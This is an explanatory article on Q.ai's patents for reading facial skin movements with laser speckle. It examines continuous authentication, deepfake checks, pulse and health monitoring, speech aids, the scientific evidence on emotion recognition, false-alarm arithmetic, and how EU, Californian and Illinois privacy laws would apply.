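A password identifies the user only at login, so someone else could take over the session later. *Using pattern analysis to provide continuous authentication* (Maizels, Wexler and Barliya, 2024; US 12,131,739) describes repeated checks to prevent this. The patent covers a method that identifies a person from skin movements, confirms during a later period that the same person is present, and acts if the movements in a third period don't match. According to the specification, the system could alert a bank, block a transfer or ask the person to call.

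However, repeating a check also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Suppose a device checks the wearer every five seconds during a ten-minute call and wrongly rejects the true wearer 1 percent of the time. It makes 120 checks, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

A bank that froze an account after a single failed check would interrupt most of its honest customers. If it acted only after two failures in a row, the chance of interrupting an honest customer would fall to about 1 percent, assuming the failures were independent. But a slipped earpiece could fail every check until the wearer adjusts it, so real errors would often follow one another.

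Waiting for a second failure also gives an impostor more time. If each check detects 95 percent of impostors, requiring two failures in a row would catch about 90 percent within ten seconds. The delay might be acceptable for reading a balance but not for a transfer that takes one second, so a bank could require a fresh passphrase for transfers.

The method also needs movement to analyze, and someone silently reading a web page may provide almost none for minutes at a time. The sensor identifies the person wearing the earpiece, who may not be the person using the keyboard. The specification suggests using it to monitor online exams, but a student could wear the earpiece while a friend typed the answers.

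### Proving that a message is genuine

Application 18/505,363 addresses deepfakes, which are artificial or altered recordings that appear to show a real person speaking. The sender's device sends the message with a second stream of data derived from light reflected off the sender's face. The recipient's equipment repeatedly checks whether the two match. If a forger replaces "fifteen" with "fifty" in the audio, the skin movements should no longer match the words.

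A match between words and movements doesn't by itself prove who was speaking. According to the specification, a celebrity's lookalike could wear the device, speak normally and pass this test. To detect the lookalike, the system would also need earlier recordings of the celebrity's movements.

The device that sends the data must also be trustworthy. In one version, the second stream contains only a yes or no, so a forger who controlled the device could set it to "yes". In another, both streams come from the same light detector, so a forged signal could make them agree. Cryptographic signatures from a secure chip would help by showing that an unaltered device had produced the data.

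The US examiner objected that the idea was obvious, not that it wouldn't work. The latest rejection, dated 14 January 2026 and reproduced by Prosecution Insights, combines two older patent applications. One, by Bakish, describes aiming a laser at a speaker's facial skin, analyzing the speckle, and comparing the result with the user's stored characteristics, including for online banking. It does not expressly mention movements before speech. The examiner found those in the other application, by Holzrichter, which describes a laser sensor that picks up skin vibrations before the sound leaves the mouth and nose.

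The examiner used other documents against the narrower claims. One describes a wearable that periodically checks its user's identity, and another an authenticity mark for a social network. For a few points, such as the small size of a laser spot, the examiner relied on "Official Notice", which treats a fact as too well known to need a document. An applicant can challenge this and ask for evidence.

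This was the seventh rejection since January 2024. Three were formally "final", but each time Q (Cue) paid to continue the examination. In January the examiner relied on new grounds, so the company's arguments against the previous ones no longer applied. The rejection still stood on 19 April 2026, and US rules gave the company until mid-July to reply. Even if the application fails, Apple could build such a system and would still own the granted patent on continuous checking.

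### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries, including one that crosses the jaw and runs up the face. The skin above that artery rises and tilts slightly, which shifts the speckle pattern. Moving blood cells also scatter the light and make the pattern change faster. The specification compares its method to photoplethysmography, which many smartwatches use to measure how the amount of reflected light changes as blood flows through the skin.

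Measuring a pulse requires far fewer images per second than reading speech. A resting adult's heart usually beats 60 to 100 times a minute, or at most about 1.7 times a second. At the device's idle rate of 20 images a second, a camera can track changes that repeat up to 10 times a second. An error of one image, or 50 milliseconds, in timing a beat would change a 30-second average by less than 0.2 percent but a one-second interval by 5 percent, so detecting an irregular rhythm would require a faster camera or careful interpolation.

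Heart sounds are much faster vibrations, and researchers measured them with laser speckle at 1,500 images a second. In tests on healthy, seated people, a laser aimed at the neck identified them by their heartbeats better than a digital stethoscope did, even in recordings made on different days. Identifying someone with a cheek sensor while they walk and talk would be harder.

Chewing can move the cheek once or twice a second, about as often as the heart beats, so a simple frequency filter can't separate chewing from the pulse. Breathing is slower, at about 12 to 20 breaths a minute, but it barely moves the cheek. It may make the head sway, but the earpiece sways with the head, so the sensor would detect little of that movement. Measurements of heart rate and breathing would be most reliable when the wearer is sitting still and silent.

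Apple also has a patent on a system that scores each device's heart-rate reading for reliability, then uses the best one or blends them (the5krunner, 2026, *Apple patent merges heart rate from watch and earbuds*). The patent doesn't concern Q.ai's technology, but a cheek sensor could provide another reading for such a system. That reading would add little if a watch already provided a good one.

A pulse can also help to identify a person. In *Person Identification using Temporal Analysis of Facial Blood Flow*, Raia, Stogiannopoulos and colleagues recognize people by how blood flows through their faces, using video that exaggerates tiny changes in the skin. In early 2020, Biometric Update's *The heart betrays even more in an age of biometrics* reported that US defence researchers had identified people by how their heartbeats moved their clothing. The same article describes a method for detecting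 deepfakes by checking whether a face on video pulses with blood. A cheek sensor's pulse reading could similarly show that the wearer is a living person. Data collected for fitness could also end up identifying someone.

### Comparing the face with its own past

Q (Cue) has also applied for a patent called "Detecting changes in neuromuscular activity over time". The device would record how a person's skin normally moves, compare later movements with this baseline, and report any differences. The specification mentions Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, stroke and Bell's palsy, which weakens one side of the face. For conditions that affect one side, the device could also compare the two cheeks. A pair of earbuds could do this if each had a sensor, but a single earpiece could not.

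The choice of baseline determines what the device can find. In one example, it compares each reading with one from 24 hours earlier. This could reveal a sudden change such as a stroke, but it could miss a slow disease. If a movement weakened by 0.1 percent a day, no daily comparison would show much, yet after a year the movement would have lost about 31 percent of its strength:

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

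Comparing the wearer with a baseline from a year earlier would show the decline, but the difference would also include the effects of ageing and perhaps of a new earpiece. The specification lists many other causes of deviation, including tiredness, alcohol, sweat, make-up and a change in the sensor's angle, and suggests using other sensors to account for them.

Identification also conflicts with health monitoring, because identification works best if a face keeps moving the same way, and health monitoring depends on detecting changes. A stroke that weakened one cheek could trigger a medical warning but also lock the wearer out of the phone they needed to call for help, so the phone would need another way to unlock.

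A rare disease makes even a fairly accurate test produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 wearers have a disease, and the device detects 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

Fewer than 2 percent of the people it flagged would have the disease. These figures are invented, but a company making a medical claim would have to measure the real ones. It would need to compare the device's results with diagnoses by doctors who hadn't seen those results. The people tested would need to resemble the intended wearers and include some with similar but harmless symptoms. The company would also have to show that warnings lead to better treatment. A device that misses a stroke could be worse than no device, because a wearer with symptoms might be reassured by the lack of a warning and delay calling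 an ambulance.

### Helping people with impaired speech

Another application, "Correcting speech impairment based on facial movements", describes a device that learns how one person forms words and produces a clearer version of their speech. If someone with a lisp says "th-tory", the device could output "story" as text or in a synthetic voice. The specification also lists stuttering, hoarseness, a quiet voice, mutism and foreign accents as impairments.

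The technology would probably suit people who have lost their voice but can still move their mouths normally, for example after surgery on the larynx, because their cheeks should produce much the same signal during silent speech as other people's. People whose facial muscles are weak or paralysed may need more help, but the sensor may have less movement to measure. For people with very little facial movement, brain implants like those Kunz and colleagues tested are more promising, though they require surgery.

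If the wearer stutters, a device could remove repeated sounds from its output. But during a block, when a word won't come out, the face may be tense and hardly move, so the device would have to wait or predict the word from context. If the prediction was wrong, the device would output a word that the wearer didn't intend and could not easily correct.

Calibration would also need to change. Q (Cue)'s usual method uses a speech recognizer to label words the wearer says aloud, but it may misunderstand impaired speech. The wearer could instead read known sentences or correct the transcript with a relative's help. If a disease progressed, they would have to recalibrate as their movements changed.

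"Personal presentation of prevocalization to improve articulation", a related patent that Trea lists as granted in October 2024, describes a device that would detect a word as the wearer prepared to say it and play it in their ear first. This might help someone practise pronunciation, but with at most half a second's warning, the prompt could easily arrive too late or interrupt the word. Trials with people who have different impairments would be needed to show whether the device makes their speech easier to understand.

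## Whether facial movements reveal emotion

An engineer can check a device's pulse reading against an electrocardiogram and its transcript against the words the wearer mouthed, but no instrument can confirm in the same way that someone is sad. Researchers have to ask people how they feel, show them something sad and assume they feel sad, or have others judge their faces. Any of these methods can be wrong, so accuracy figures for emotion recognition need more careful reading than those for speech.

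Q.ai's documents contain several proposals for reading emotion, and some look much more achievable than others.

### Movement, expression, micro-expression and feeling

The zygomaticus muscle pulls up a corner of the mouth when it contracts, and a sensor can measure that movement. A smile is an expression, a combination of movements that people recognize and name. A feeling is what the person experiences, such as amusement or relief. Smiling and amusement can each occur without the other.

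Researchers often describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives each visible movement a number, such as 12 for raising the corners of the mouth. A 12 means only that the person made that movement, so concluding that they are happy requires a further inference.

A micro-expression is a very brief, involuntary facial movement. City University of Hong Kong's *System for Image Processing, a Method of Facial Expression Detection* gives a duration of 0.065 to 0.5 seconds. It adds that such movements reveal true emotions, often ones a person is trying to hide, but this is a theory rather than a measurement. Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, filmed people reacting honestly or deceptively to emotional pictures. They found micro-expressions in only 2 percent of 697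 expressions, and each one affected only the upper or only the lower half of the face. A sensor that records only the cheek could therefore miss some of them.

Q (Cue)'s long specification uses "micro-expression" more broadly than usual. It allows micro-expressions the same range of sizes and durations as micromovements, so they can last several seconds, and it describes them as involuntary only "in some cases". A faint, slow, deliberate smile would count. Research on micro-expressions in the usual sense may therefore not apply to much of what Q.ai's device would measure.

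The device could record the short movements if it was already running at full speed. At 100 to 200 images a second, a movement of 0.065 seconds spans 6 to 13 images. At the idle rate of 20 images a second, it spans one or two, too few to show how the skin moved.

### What Q.ai's documents propose

The abstract behind the news reports only names "an emotional state" in a list. The long specification develops this idea in three directions.

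The first is reading reactions to content. While someone reads, watches or listens, the device detects a micro-expression and looks up the matching "non-verbalized perception", meaning a thought, feeling or impression the person has not put into words. Examples include interest, discomfort, anxiety, frustration, happiness and sadness. The specification also suggests using someone's reaction to a question to work out whether they are lying.

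The device then acts on the result. If a news article or podcast bores the wearer, the device can summarize the article or play the podcast at 1.5 times the speed. It can show a coupon to someone who reacted to an advertisement, update a profile of the wearer, or report the reaction to the company that made the content. In one example, the wearer's excitement about tweets usually measures 50 to 60, but rises to 90 for one tweet, so the device retweets it. That would be a bad idea even with a perfect sensor, because people also get excited about posts they hate.

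In a second group of proposals, the device would respond to the wearer's engagement, or how much attention they are paying. It could send calls to voicemail while the wearer concentrates, or hold back text messages until engagement has been low for 45 seconds. If the wearer is fidgeting when they should be paying attention, it could make a notification more eye-catching. The specification includes an example reading of 80 percent engaged, 85 percent pondering and 50 percent anxious, but no method for establishing such percentages.

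The third proposal is an avatar, a virtual face that copies the wearer's expressions while a voice speaks their words. If the wearer's cheek rises, the avatar smiles. Copying an expression doesn't require inferring the emotion behind it, since a polite smile should still look like a polite smile on the avatar. The specification adds optional features that infer an emotional state, let the wearer choose an emotion for the avatar to show, or leave out unwanted movements such as yawns.

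Trea lists all three only as applications, and the one for the avatar is US 2025/0095651. None is among the patents that Patent Leaderboard shows the company receiving in the first half of 2025. Justia reproduces the abstracts of eleven patents granted between October 2024 and February 2025. None of these abstracts mentions emotion, but an abstract doesn't cover every claim, so a narrower claim in one of the patents could still refer to a facial expression.

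The specification also ends with about 500 numbered clauses that look like claims. In one, the non-verbalized perceptions include an emotional state. Such clauses give no patent protection by themselves, but applicants write them as material for future claims.

Reading reactions this way is also an older idea. *Computer-Based Micro-Expression Analysis*, a patent application published by the European Patent Office in 2019 and dating back to a 2016 US filing, describes filming someone during a presentation and analyzing their micro-expressions. Software compares the results with what the person was being shown at that moment and changes how it interacts with them. Q (Cue) would mainly be adding the reflected laser light, so an examiner could well object to a broad claim.

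### The case for a link between faces and feelings

To get from a moving cheek to a feeling, a device relies on four assumptions:

1. Feelings produce activity in the facial muscles.
2. Different feelings produce different activity.
3. Enough of that activity reaches the cheek.
4. What a model learns from some people also holds for others.

There is good evidence that people in different cultures tend to interpret certain facial expressions in the same way. In the late 1960s Ekman and Friesen read short stories to people in Papua New Guinea who had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to choose the photograph of a face that fitted each story. They mostly chose the faces Americans would have expected. Ekman concluded that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise each have an expression that people everywhere share. But the experiments tested how people interpret posed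 faces, not how often an angry person makes the angry face. Choosing from two or three photographs is also easier than naming an emotion unaided.

EMG provides more direct evidence. Washington State University's *Facial Electromyography (EMG)* describes the usual placement of electrodes on the corrugator above the eyebrow, the zygomaticus in the cheek and the muscle under the eye. The electrodes pick up reactions too faint to see. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) recorded 68 women as they looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read words. The corrugator, which draws the brows together in a frown, tensed when the material was unpleasant and relaxed when it was pleasant. The zygomaticus followed the women's feelings less closely.

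The face responds to whether something is pleasant, a dimension psychologists call valence. Valence is much less specific than an emotion, since anger, fear and disgust are all unpleasant. A pulse reading could help separate calm from excitement, but not fear from anger.

Tel Aviv University has tested something close to Q.ai's proposal for reading reactions. According to CFTAU, which represents the university's supporters in Canada, the researchers studied dozens of pairs in which one person described two films and the other then chose which to watch. They tracked facial movements invisible to the naked eye and found that listeners consistently preferred the film for which they had copied more of the speaker's positive expressions during the description. Tel Aviv University's *When Your Face Decides Before You Do* quotes the researcher Liron Amihai, who thinks future systems may identify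 preferences "without asking a single question".

This design avoids having to confirm what the listener felt, because the researchers could check the prediction against the listener's choice. A music app could similarly check whether a wearer skips the song. However, "consistently" describes a pattern across many choices. Even if a link is statistically solid, predictions based on it can still be wrong for a large share of individual choices.

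### The case against

In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who held different theories of emotion, published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of about a thousand papers. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected expression, and how often people who make that expression feel the emotion.

On average, adults scowled in about 30 percent of cases when they were angry. That is more than chance would produce, but most anger came without a scowl. People also scowl when they are confused, concentrating or hearing a bad joke. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer how a person feels from facial movements alone, without knowing the situation.

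To take an invented figure, suppose people also scowl in 5 percent of the moments when they aren't angry. A scowl would then be six times as common in anger as at other times, so it would be evidence of anger. But a device that relied on scowls would still miss 70 percent of angry moments.

The review's main objection is about how people's faces move when they feel an emotion, so the enormous improvement in recognition software over the seven years since doesn't resolve it. Software that detected every scowl perfectly would still not detect whether the person was angry.

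Later research has strengthened the evidence that facial expressions vary with the situation. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used a neural network to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, and about 70 percent of these associations held across twelve regions of the world. But the researchers had no record of what the people in the videos felt, and a wedding guest may smile because it is expected.

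Few researchers deny that faces carry some information about feelings, and there is fairly good evidence that they show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But the evidence is poor that a particular movement reveals the same emotion in everyone who makes it. Emotional AI Lab's *What is emotional AI?* similarly calls the effectiveness of reading emotion from faces "highly debatable", especially when a system uses Ekman's six categories. It adds that what a system detects is "never quite what a person feels".

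### What a sensor on the cheek would miss

The corrugator, which gave the clearest signal in the experiment by Larsen and colleagues, lies above the eyebrow, outside the area that Q.ai's earpiece would light. The earpiece would also detect little of the expressions that the specification uses as examples. The specification describes confusion as a sequence in which the eyebrows draw together, the forehead wrinkles and the eyes narrow, and its signs of attention include a raised brow, wide eyes and blinking. The glasses could detect these movements if Apple added the optional sensing heads around the eyes.

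Emteq, a company that makes glasses for reading expressions, measures both areas. In a talk transcribed by Life Science Market Research, the company said its optical sensors track skin movement up to 6,000 times a second without cameras or skin contact, and approach the sensitivity of EMG. Kiprijanovska and colleagues (2023) tested the glasses on 27 young adults who smiled, frowned, raised their eyebrows or squeezed their eyes shut. A model told these four expressions and a neutral face apart with 93 percent accuracy in people whose recordings it hadn't trained on.

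That result is encouraging for the avatar because it shows that optical sensors near the face can recognize expressions in new wearers. But the participants made the expressions on request, so the result doesn't show whether anyone who smiled was happy. The *OCOsense Brochure* advertises the glasses for measuring valence in research, which is a more cautious aim than naming emotions, but it also promises to show companies how users "really feel" about a product.

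Speech makes the cheek harder to interpret. People say "ee" by spreading their lips with some of the muscles they use to smile. Q (Cue)'s specification lists the same five muscles for micro-expressions as for speech, including the genioglossus, a tongue muscle with no obvious part in facial expressions. Larsen and colleagues expected the cheek to be the poorer guide because people have finer control over the lower face, which they use to speak and to put on socially suitable expressions.

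Facial movements can still signal emotion when people talk. Cuve, Sowden-Carvalho and Cook (2026), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics and substates underlie emotional signalling in facial movements*, recorded people signalling happiness, sadness and anger, both silently and while speaking. A few patterns of movement reliably separated the three emotions in both conditions. Some of the information that distinguished them came in brief phases of the movement, which a still photograph could miss. The patterns also closely predicted which emotion other people saw in the faces.

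This finding suits a sensor that tracks movement. But the participants were trying to convey an emotion, as an actor does. People who feel sad at work often try to hide it, and Cuve and colleagues did not test whether faces reveal emotions that people are hiding.

Once a device has recognized the words, it could use them to correct its reading of the expression. If the wearer said "cheese", it can compare the movement with the way they normally say "cheese" and treat only the difference as a possible smile. Any error in recognizing the words would then cause an error in reading the emotion. Wearers may also mouth silent words with extra care to help the recognizer, and a model trained on ordinary conversation may classify them as tense or enthusiastic.

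### From the laboratory to a new wearer

Some published accuracy figures look almost perfect. *Convolutional Attention-Based Mechanism for facial microexpression recognition* (2025) reports 99.12 percent accuracy on CASME-II, a standard collection of micro-expressions filmed in a laboratory. It also reports a precision of 98.3 percent (the share of the system's detections that were right), a recall of 98.7 percent (the share of real cases it found) and an F1 score of 99.4 percent. The F1 score is a kind of average of the other two:

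F1 = 2 × 0.983 × 0.987 ÷ (0.983 + 0.987) ≈ 0.985

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even if the accuracy is right, it comes from a test on short clips that experts had selected because they contained a micro-expression. A wearable would have to find micro-expressions in hours of talking and chewing.

Results for engagement have been more modest. eLearningInside's *Can You Measure Learner Engagement by Watching a Student's Face?* reports that some early studies were right well under half the time, and others concluded that engagement couldn't be measured this way. In a 2017 study, tracking facial movement instead of using still images raised accuracy from 29 to 68 percent, which fits the findings of Cuve and colleagues. Still, a device that was wrong a third of the time would often hold back the wrong calls.

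Errors are also more common for some people than for others. Irish Tech News points to differences by age, skin tone, disability and culture, and warns that a model trained on narrow data predicts less reliably for people the data doesn't represent. Infrared light may reduce the effect of skin tone, because melanin absorbs less of it than of visible light. It wouldn't help with cultural differences, so someone who learned to keep a straight face in front of a manager would still be misread as unmoved.

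Q (Cue) suggests comparing a person's reaction with their earlier ones, as in the example of the tweets. This is probably the best idea in its emotion proposals, because it allows for people whose faces move very little. However, the earlier reactions need labels. Choices such as skipping a song could label preferences, but the wearer would have to label feelings by reporting them honestly many times.

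### Faces that would mislead the device

A shop assistant who smiles at a rude customer contracts the zygomaticus much as an amused person does. Researchers in Ekman's tradition also look for a tightening of the muscle around the eye, which raises the cheek and wrinkles the skin beside the eye. The sensor might detect the raised cheek, but a broad deliberate smile can raise it too. If the device had data showing that the wearer was at work, it could classify the smile as polite, but that classification would be based mainly on the situation.

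Someone lifting a heavy suitcase may clench their jaw and stretch their lips sideways, as a person in pain might. A May 2026 notice on Neuroscience News' *facial movements* page announced a study that uses spikes in high-speed facial micromovements as a measure of pain. A wearable that used such a measure would need to be tested on people who are straining but not in pain. A motion sensor could help by showing that the wearer was lifting something.

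After a stroke, one side of the face may hardly move. An earpiece on that side could miss the wearer's pleasure during a laugh, while one on the other side might detect it. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the whole face, so a delighted person can look indifferent. Recalibration could make the device more sensitive to small movements, but it can't detect movements that no longer occur. These wearers would also be among the people most likely to want a speech aid, and an avatar that gave them a false blank expression as they spoke would serve them badly.

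Sarcasm can make both the face and the words misleading. Someone who says "Great, another meeting" with a tight smile has produced a positive word and a raised mouth corner. Q (Cue)'s specification proposes using the wearer's emotional state to help interpret what they say, which could make such a misreading worse. A language model with access to the wearer's calendar, showing four earlier meetings that day, would probably interpret the remark better than the sensor.

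The specification suggests that a lack of facial movement may indicate low engagement, but a person absorbed in a difficult chapter and a person daydreaming may both sit almost motionless. If the device mistook the reader for a daydreamer, it would deliver all the waiting messages while the reader was concentrating. Gaze direction would help distinguish the two, but a sensor aimed at the cheek doesn't record it.

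### How many alerts would be right

A detector for an uncommon feeling has the same problem with false alarms as a test for a rare disease. Suppose that a wearer is distressed 5 percent of the time. A detector catches 80 percent of that distress and wrongly reports distress in 10 percent of the other moments. Over 1,000 checks:

distressed: 50 checks × 0.80 = 40 correct alerts

not distressed: 950 checks × 0.10 = 95 false alerts

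share of alerts that are right: 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Seven out of ten alerts sent to a friend would be false. For 90 percent of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from one in 10 calm moments to about one in 200, while still catching as much distress. That is unlikely because, for example, a person who scowls when concentrating would set it off every working day. A second reading of the same face would probably repeat the mistake.

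The same detector's alerts would be right more often where distress is common. If callers to a crisis line were distressed in half of all checks, about 89 percent of the alerts would be right, though the people answering the phones would presumably have noticed the distress already.

Screening crowds is at the other extreme. HTX's *How AI uses micro-vibrations on the face to detect emotions* describes a Singaporean government agency testing such a system at a public event. The system picks out people who seem agitated or anxious so that security staff can look at them more closely. If 10 of 10,000 visitors planned a crime and the detector had the error rates above, it would flag 8 of them along with 999 others. Some of those 999 might really be anxious, perhaps because they had lost a child in the crowd, and detecting their anxiety wouldn't show the reason for it.

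The harm from an error depends on who receives the alert. If a podcast app wrongly classifies a listener as bored and speeds up playback, the listener can slow it down again. An employee may never learn that their manager received a wrong "disengaged" score. Some laws ban most emotion recognition at work.

### Apple's earlier interest in reading faces

Ten years before it bought Q.ai, Apple bought Emotient, a San Diego firm whose software detected emotions in images of faces. Its main users were advertisers, doctors and retailers. *Apple Acquires Startup That Reads Emotions From Facial Expressions* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Apple confirmed the purchase but didn't say what it would do with the firm. Emotient had raised $8 million but had failed to find new funding, so the purchase is weak evidence that its software worked well.

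Apple has since released products that copy facial expressions without labeling them by emotion, such as the Animoji cartoon faces on the iPhone and the Personas that represent wearers of its Vision Pro headset. The avatars Q.ai proposes would fit easily among these products.

Apple also applied for a patent on a more limited way to use emotion. Biometric Update's *Future Siri could read human emotion through voice, facial recognition* describes application US 2019/0348037, in which Siri uses a device's camera as well as its microphone. Software identifies which facial muscles have moved, classifies the expression with FACS and gives it a score. An annoyed expression may mean that Siri misunderstood the request.

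This is a much easier problem than reading emotion all day. The software chooses between two broad states, at a known moment, just after an event that could have caused either. It can still be wrong, for example when Siri correctly reads out a message that contains bad news. But if Siri misunderstood one request in five, a detector with the same error rates as the distress detector would be right in two out of three alerts:

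(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 67%

Siri could respond to an alert by asking whether it had understood the user, so a false alert would cause a delay of only a second or two. A cheek sensor in an earbud could provide the same kind of hint without a camera, although it could not detect a frown.

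## What privacy law and consent would require

A person who switches on silent dictation agrees to let a device work out their words. Software could also use the same recording of their cheek to work out who they are, how fast their heart is beating, whether one side of their face has weakened and, less reliably, what they feel. Agreeing to dictation doesn't mean agreeing to any of this, especially since the wearer may not know it's possible. Each kind of inference should therefore require its own permission, rather than one permission covering everything the sensor can be used for.

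Phone apps generally have to ask to use the microphone, but once the user agrees, the phone doesn't control what the app infers from the sound. Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* calls it concerning that Q.ai's patent covers emotional states, but adds that cameras can already detect them. This weakens the claim that Q.ai's sensor is uniquely dangerous, but it is also a reason to tighten the rules for cameras. An earpiece worn all day could also record things that most cameras miss, including words its wearer began to form but held back.

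If a device asked about every inference for every app, six inferences and ten apps would mean 60 decisions, and most people would soon tap "Allow" without reading. The device could avoid most of these questions by inferring only words at first. It could then ask about the pulse, for example, when the wearer first opened a fitness feature that needed it.

A recognizer may also have to calculate things that nobody asked for. To adapt to one person's face, it has to store how that face moves, which could help to identify them. A permission screen could cover what the device keeps, displays, shares or acts on, but it could not sensibly cover every intermediate number.

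### What the usual safeguards leave open

Processing the signal on the device would keep it off a company's servers, where an employee or a hacker might reach it. Privacy Guides says it is unclear whether Apple would do this. Language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the size used in recent silent-speech experiments, could probably run on a phone. A larger model would need a server, but the phone could send it a few candidate sentences instead of the skin signal. However, local processing doesn't limit what the device infers. A phone could infer that its owner is anxious and pass the word "anxious" to an app.

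Deleting the raw signal prevents anyone from analyzing it later. If a company keeps it, someone who dictated messages in 2027 might find in 2032 that new software had searched the old recordings for early signs of Parkinson's disease. But a company could delete the camera images and keep the features calculated from them. Those features contain everything the recognizer uses, and probably enough to help identify the wearer.

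Some functions require stored data. The device needs a stored pattern to recognize its owner, and a baseline from a year earlier to detect a decline over that year. Deleting the data also makes mistakes harder to challenge, because nobody can rerun the analysis.

Separate permissions would let a wearer allow dictation and refuse emotion recognition, but an app that receives only words can still infer the wearer's mood from a sentence like "I can't do this any more". The wearer also can't see whether the software applies the setting, so independent experts would have to inspect the software. A permission screen does little to protect an employee whose manager expects them to tap "Allow", and it doesn't protect a passer-by who never sees it.

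### What Apple has promised for similar data

Apple has published no privacy terms for Q.ai's technology, but its existing products give some idea of what it might do.

Face ID works fully on the device, according to Privacy Guides. Apple says the phone stores an encrypted mathematical representation of the face, protected by a separate security processor. An app that uses Face ID to log someone in receives only a pass or fail result. Apple could treat identification by cheek movements the same way. Dictation is different because people usually dictate words in order to send them somewhere.

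Eye tracking in the Vision Pro headset is a closer comparison. The headset continuously follows its wearer's gaze, which could reveal what attracts them. When Apple launched the headset in 2024, it said the device did not share where people look with apps, websites or Apple itself. When the wearer taps their fingers together to select something, the app receives the selection but not what they looked at before choosing. A silent-speech device could similarly give apps only the words the wearer confirms, without hesitations, abandoned words or the facial movements themselves.

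Apple has been less strict about facial expressions. Since 2017, iPhone apps with permission to use the camera have been able to get live measurements of how far a user is smiling or lowering their brows, which they need to animate characters. Apple's App Store rules forbid developers from using data from facial-mapping tools for advertising. Users still grant permission only for the camera, so Apple would have to catch any developer who secretly used the measurements to estimate mood.

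Accidental activation can become a privacy problem, as it did with Siri. In 2019 Apple suspended a programme in which contractors listened to Siri recordings, some of them made by mistake, and later made participation optional for users. It also agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, while denying wrongdoing. A silent-speech device that started by mistake could capture words that nobody nearby had heard.

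### How laws would classify the signal

Laws are harder to change than a company's promises. But none of the main laws has a category for skin movement, so the protection they give depends largely on how a company uses the signal.

The table compares three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. The last column covers the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), whose categories appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024). That column leaves aside for now whether the signal is neural data.

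| What the device infers | GDPR | EU AI Act | CCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Personal data | No special category | Sensitive if they form a text or email to someone else |
| Identity | Biometric data with special protection | High-risk if the system identifies people remotely | Sensitive |
| Signs of illness | Health data with special protection | High-risk if the system sorts people by health using biometric data | Sensitive |
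| Emotion | Personal data, specially protected if it reveals health | High-risk in general, and banned at work and school | Personal, but not sensitive in itself |
| Intention to speak | Personal data | Possibly emotion recognition | Personal, but not sensitive in itself |

Under the GDPR, data about someone's body or behaviour are biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The law gives biometric data special protection when a company processes them to identify someone. The same cheek signal could therefore be ordinary personal data when a device uses it to write a text message, but specially protected data when the device uses it to unlock a phone. Companies may not process specially protected data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

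Health data are harder to define. The GDPR's definition covers data that reveal information about a person's health. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data can be specially protected even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. A wearer could argue that a recording from which software could detect Parkinson's disease is health data from the start. A company could reply that almost any video of a person walking would then be health data too. The wearer's argument becomes much stronger once the company looks for signs of disease.

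The GDPR also supports asking about each inference separately. Consent must be specific, and an explanatory passage in the law presumes that it isn't freely given if people can't agree separately to different uses where appropriate. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using ordinary personal data. For instance, a company might claim a "legitimate interest" in measuring boredom instead of asking for consent.

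Such a claim can fail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analyzing emotions in voice recordings. The regulator treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and didn't need to classify them as biometric.

### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly.

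It is uncertain whether laser speckle from a cheek is a scan of face geometry. A company could argue that the sensor records movement, not geometry. A wearer could answer that the device scans the face's geometry over time, because it places spots on the chin, jaw and cheek and tracks their movements.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law covers face data only if the data can identify someone. That would help a company whose dictation signal couldn't identify anyone, but it might not help Apple, because Q (Cue)'s specification likens each person's pattern of movements to a fingerprint.

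Apple has a better defence if the data stays on the device. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a case about Face ID and Touch ID, finding that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data because users stored it on their own devices and controlled it. Under that reasoning, local processing could remove most of Apple's duties under this law, even if the device inferred a great deal about its wearer.

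### Emotions and intentions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. It defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone.

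The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says to interpret "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR's narrower definition. If regulators did so, some emotion detectors would fall outside the rules because they can't identify people. Q.ai's device would probably be covered under either definition, because its makers also proposed using the movements to identify people.

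An avatar that smiles when its wearer smiles should fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, because the software copies the expression without inferring an emotion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile, which is not emotion recognition for the same reason. The definition would cover the avatar software if it also labelled the wearer as happy.

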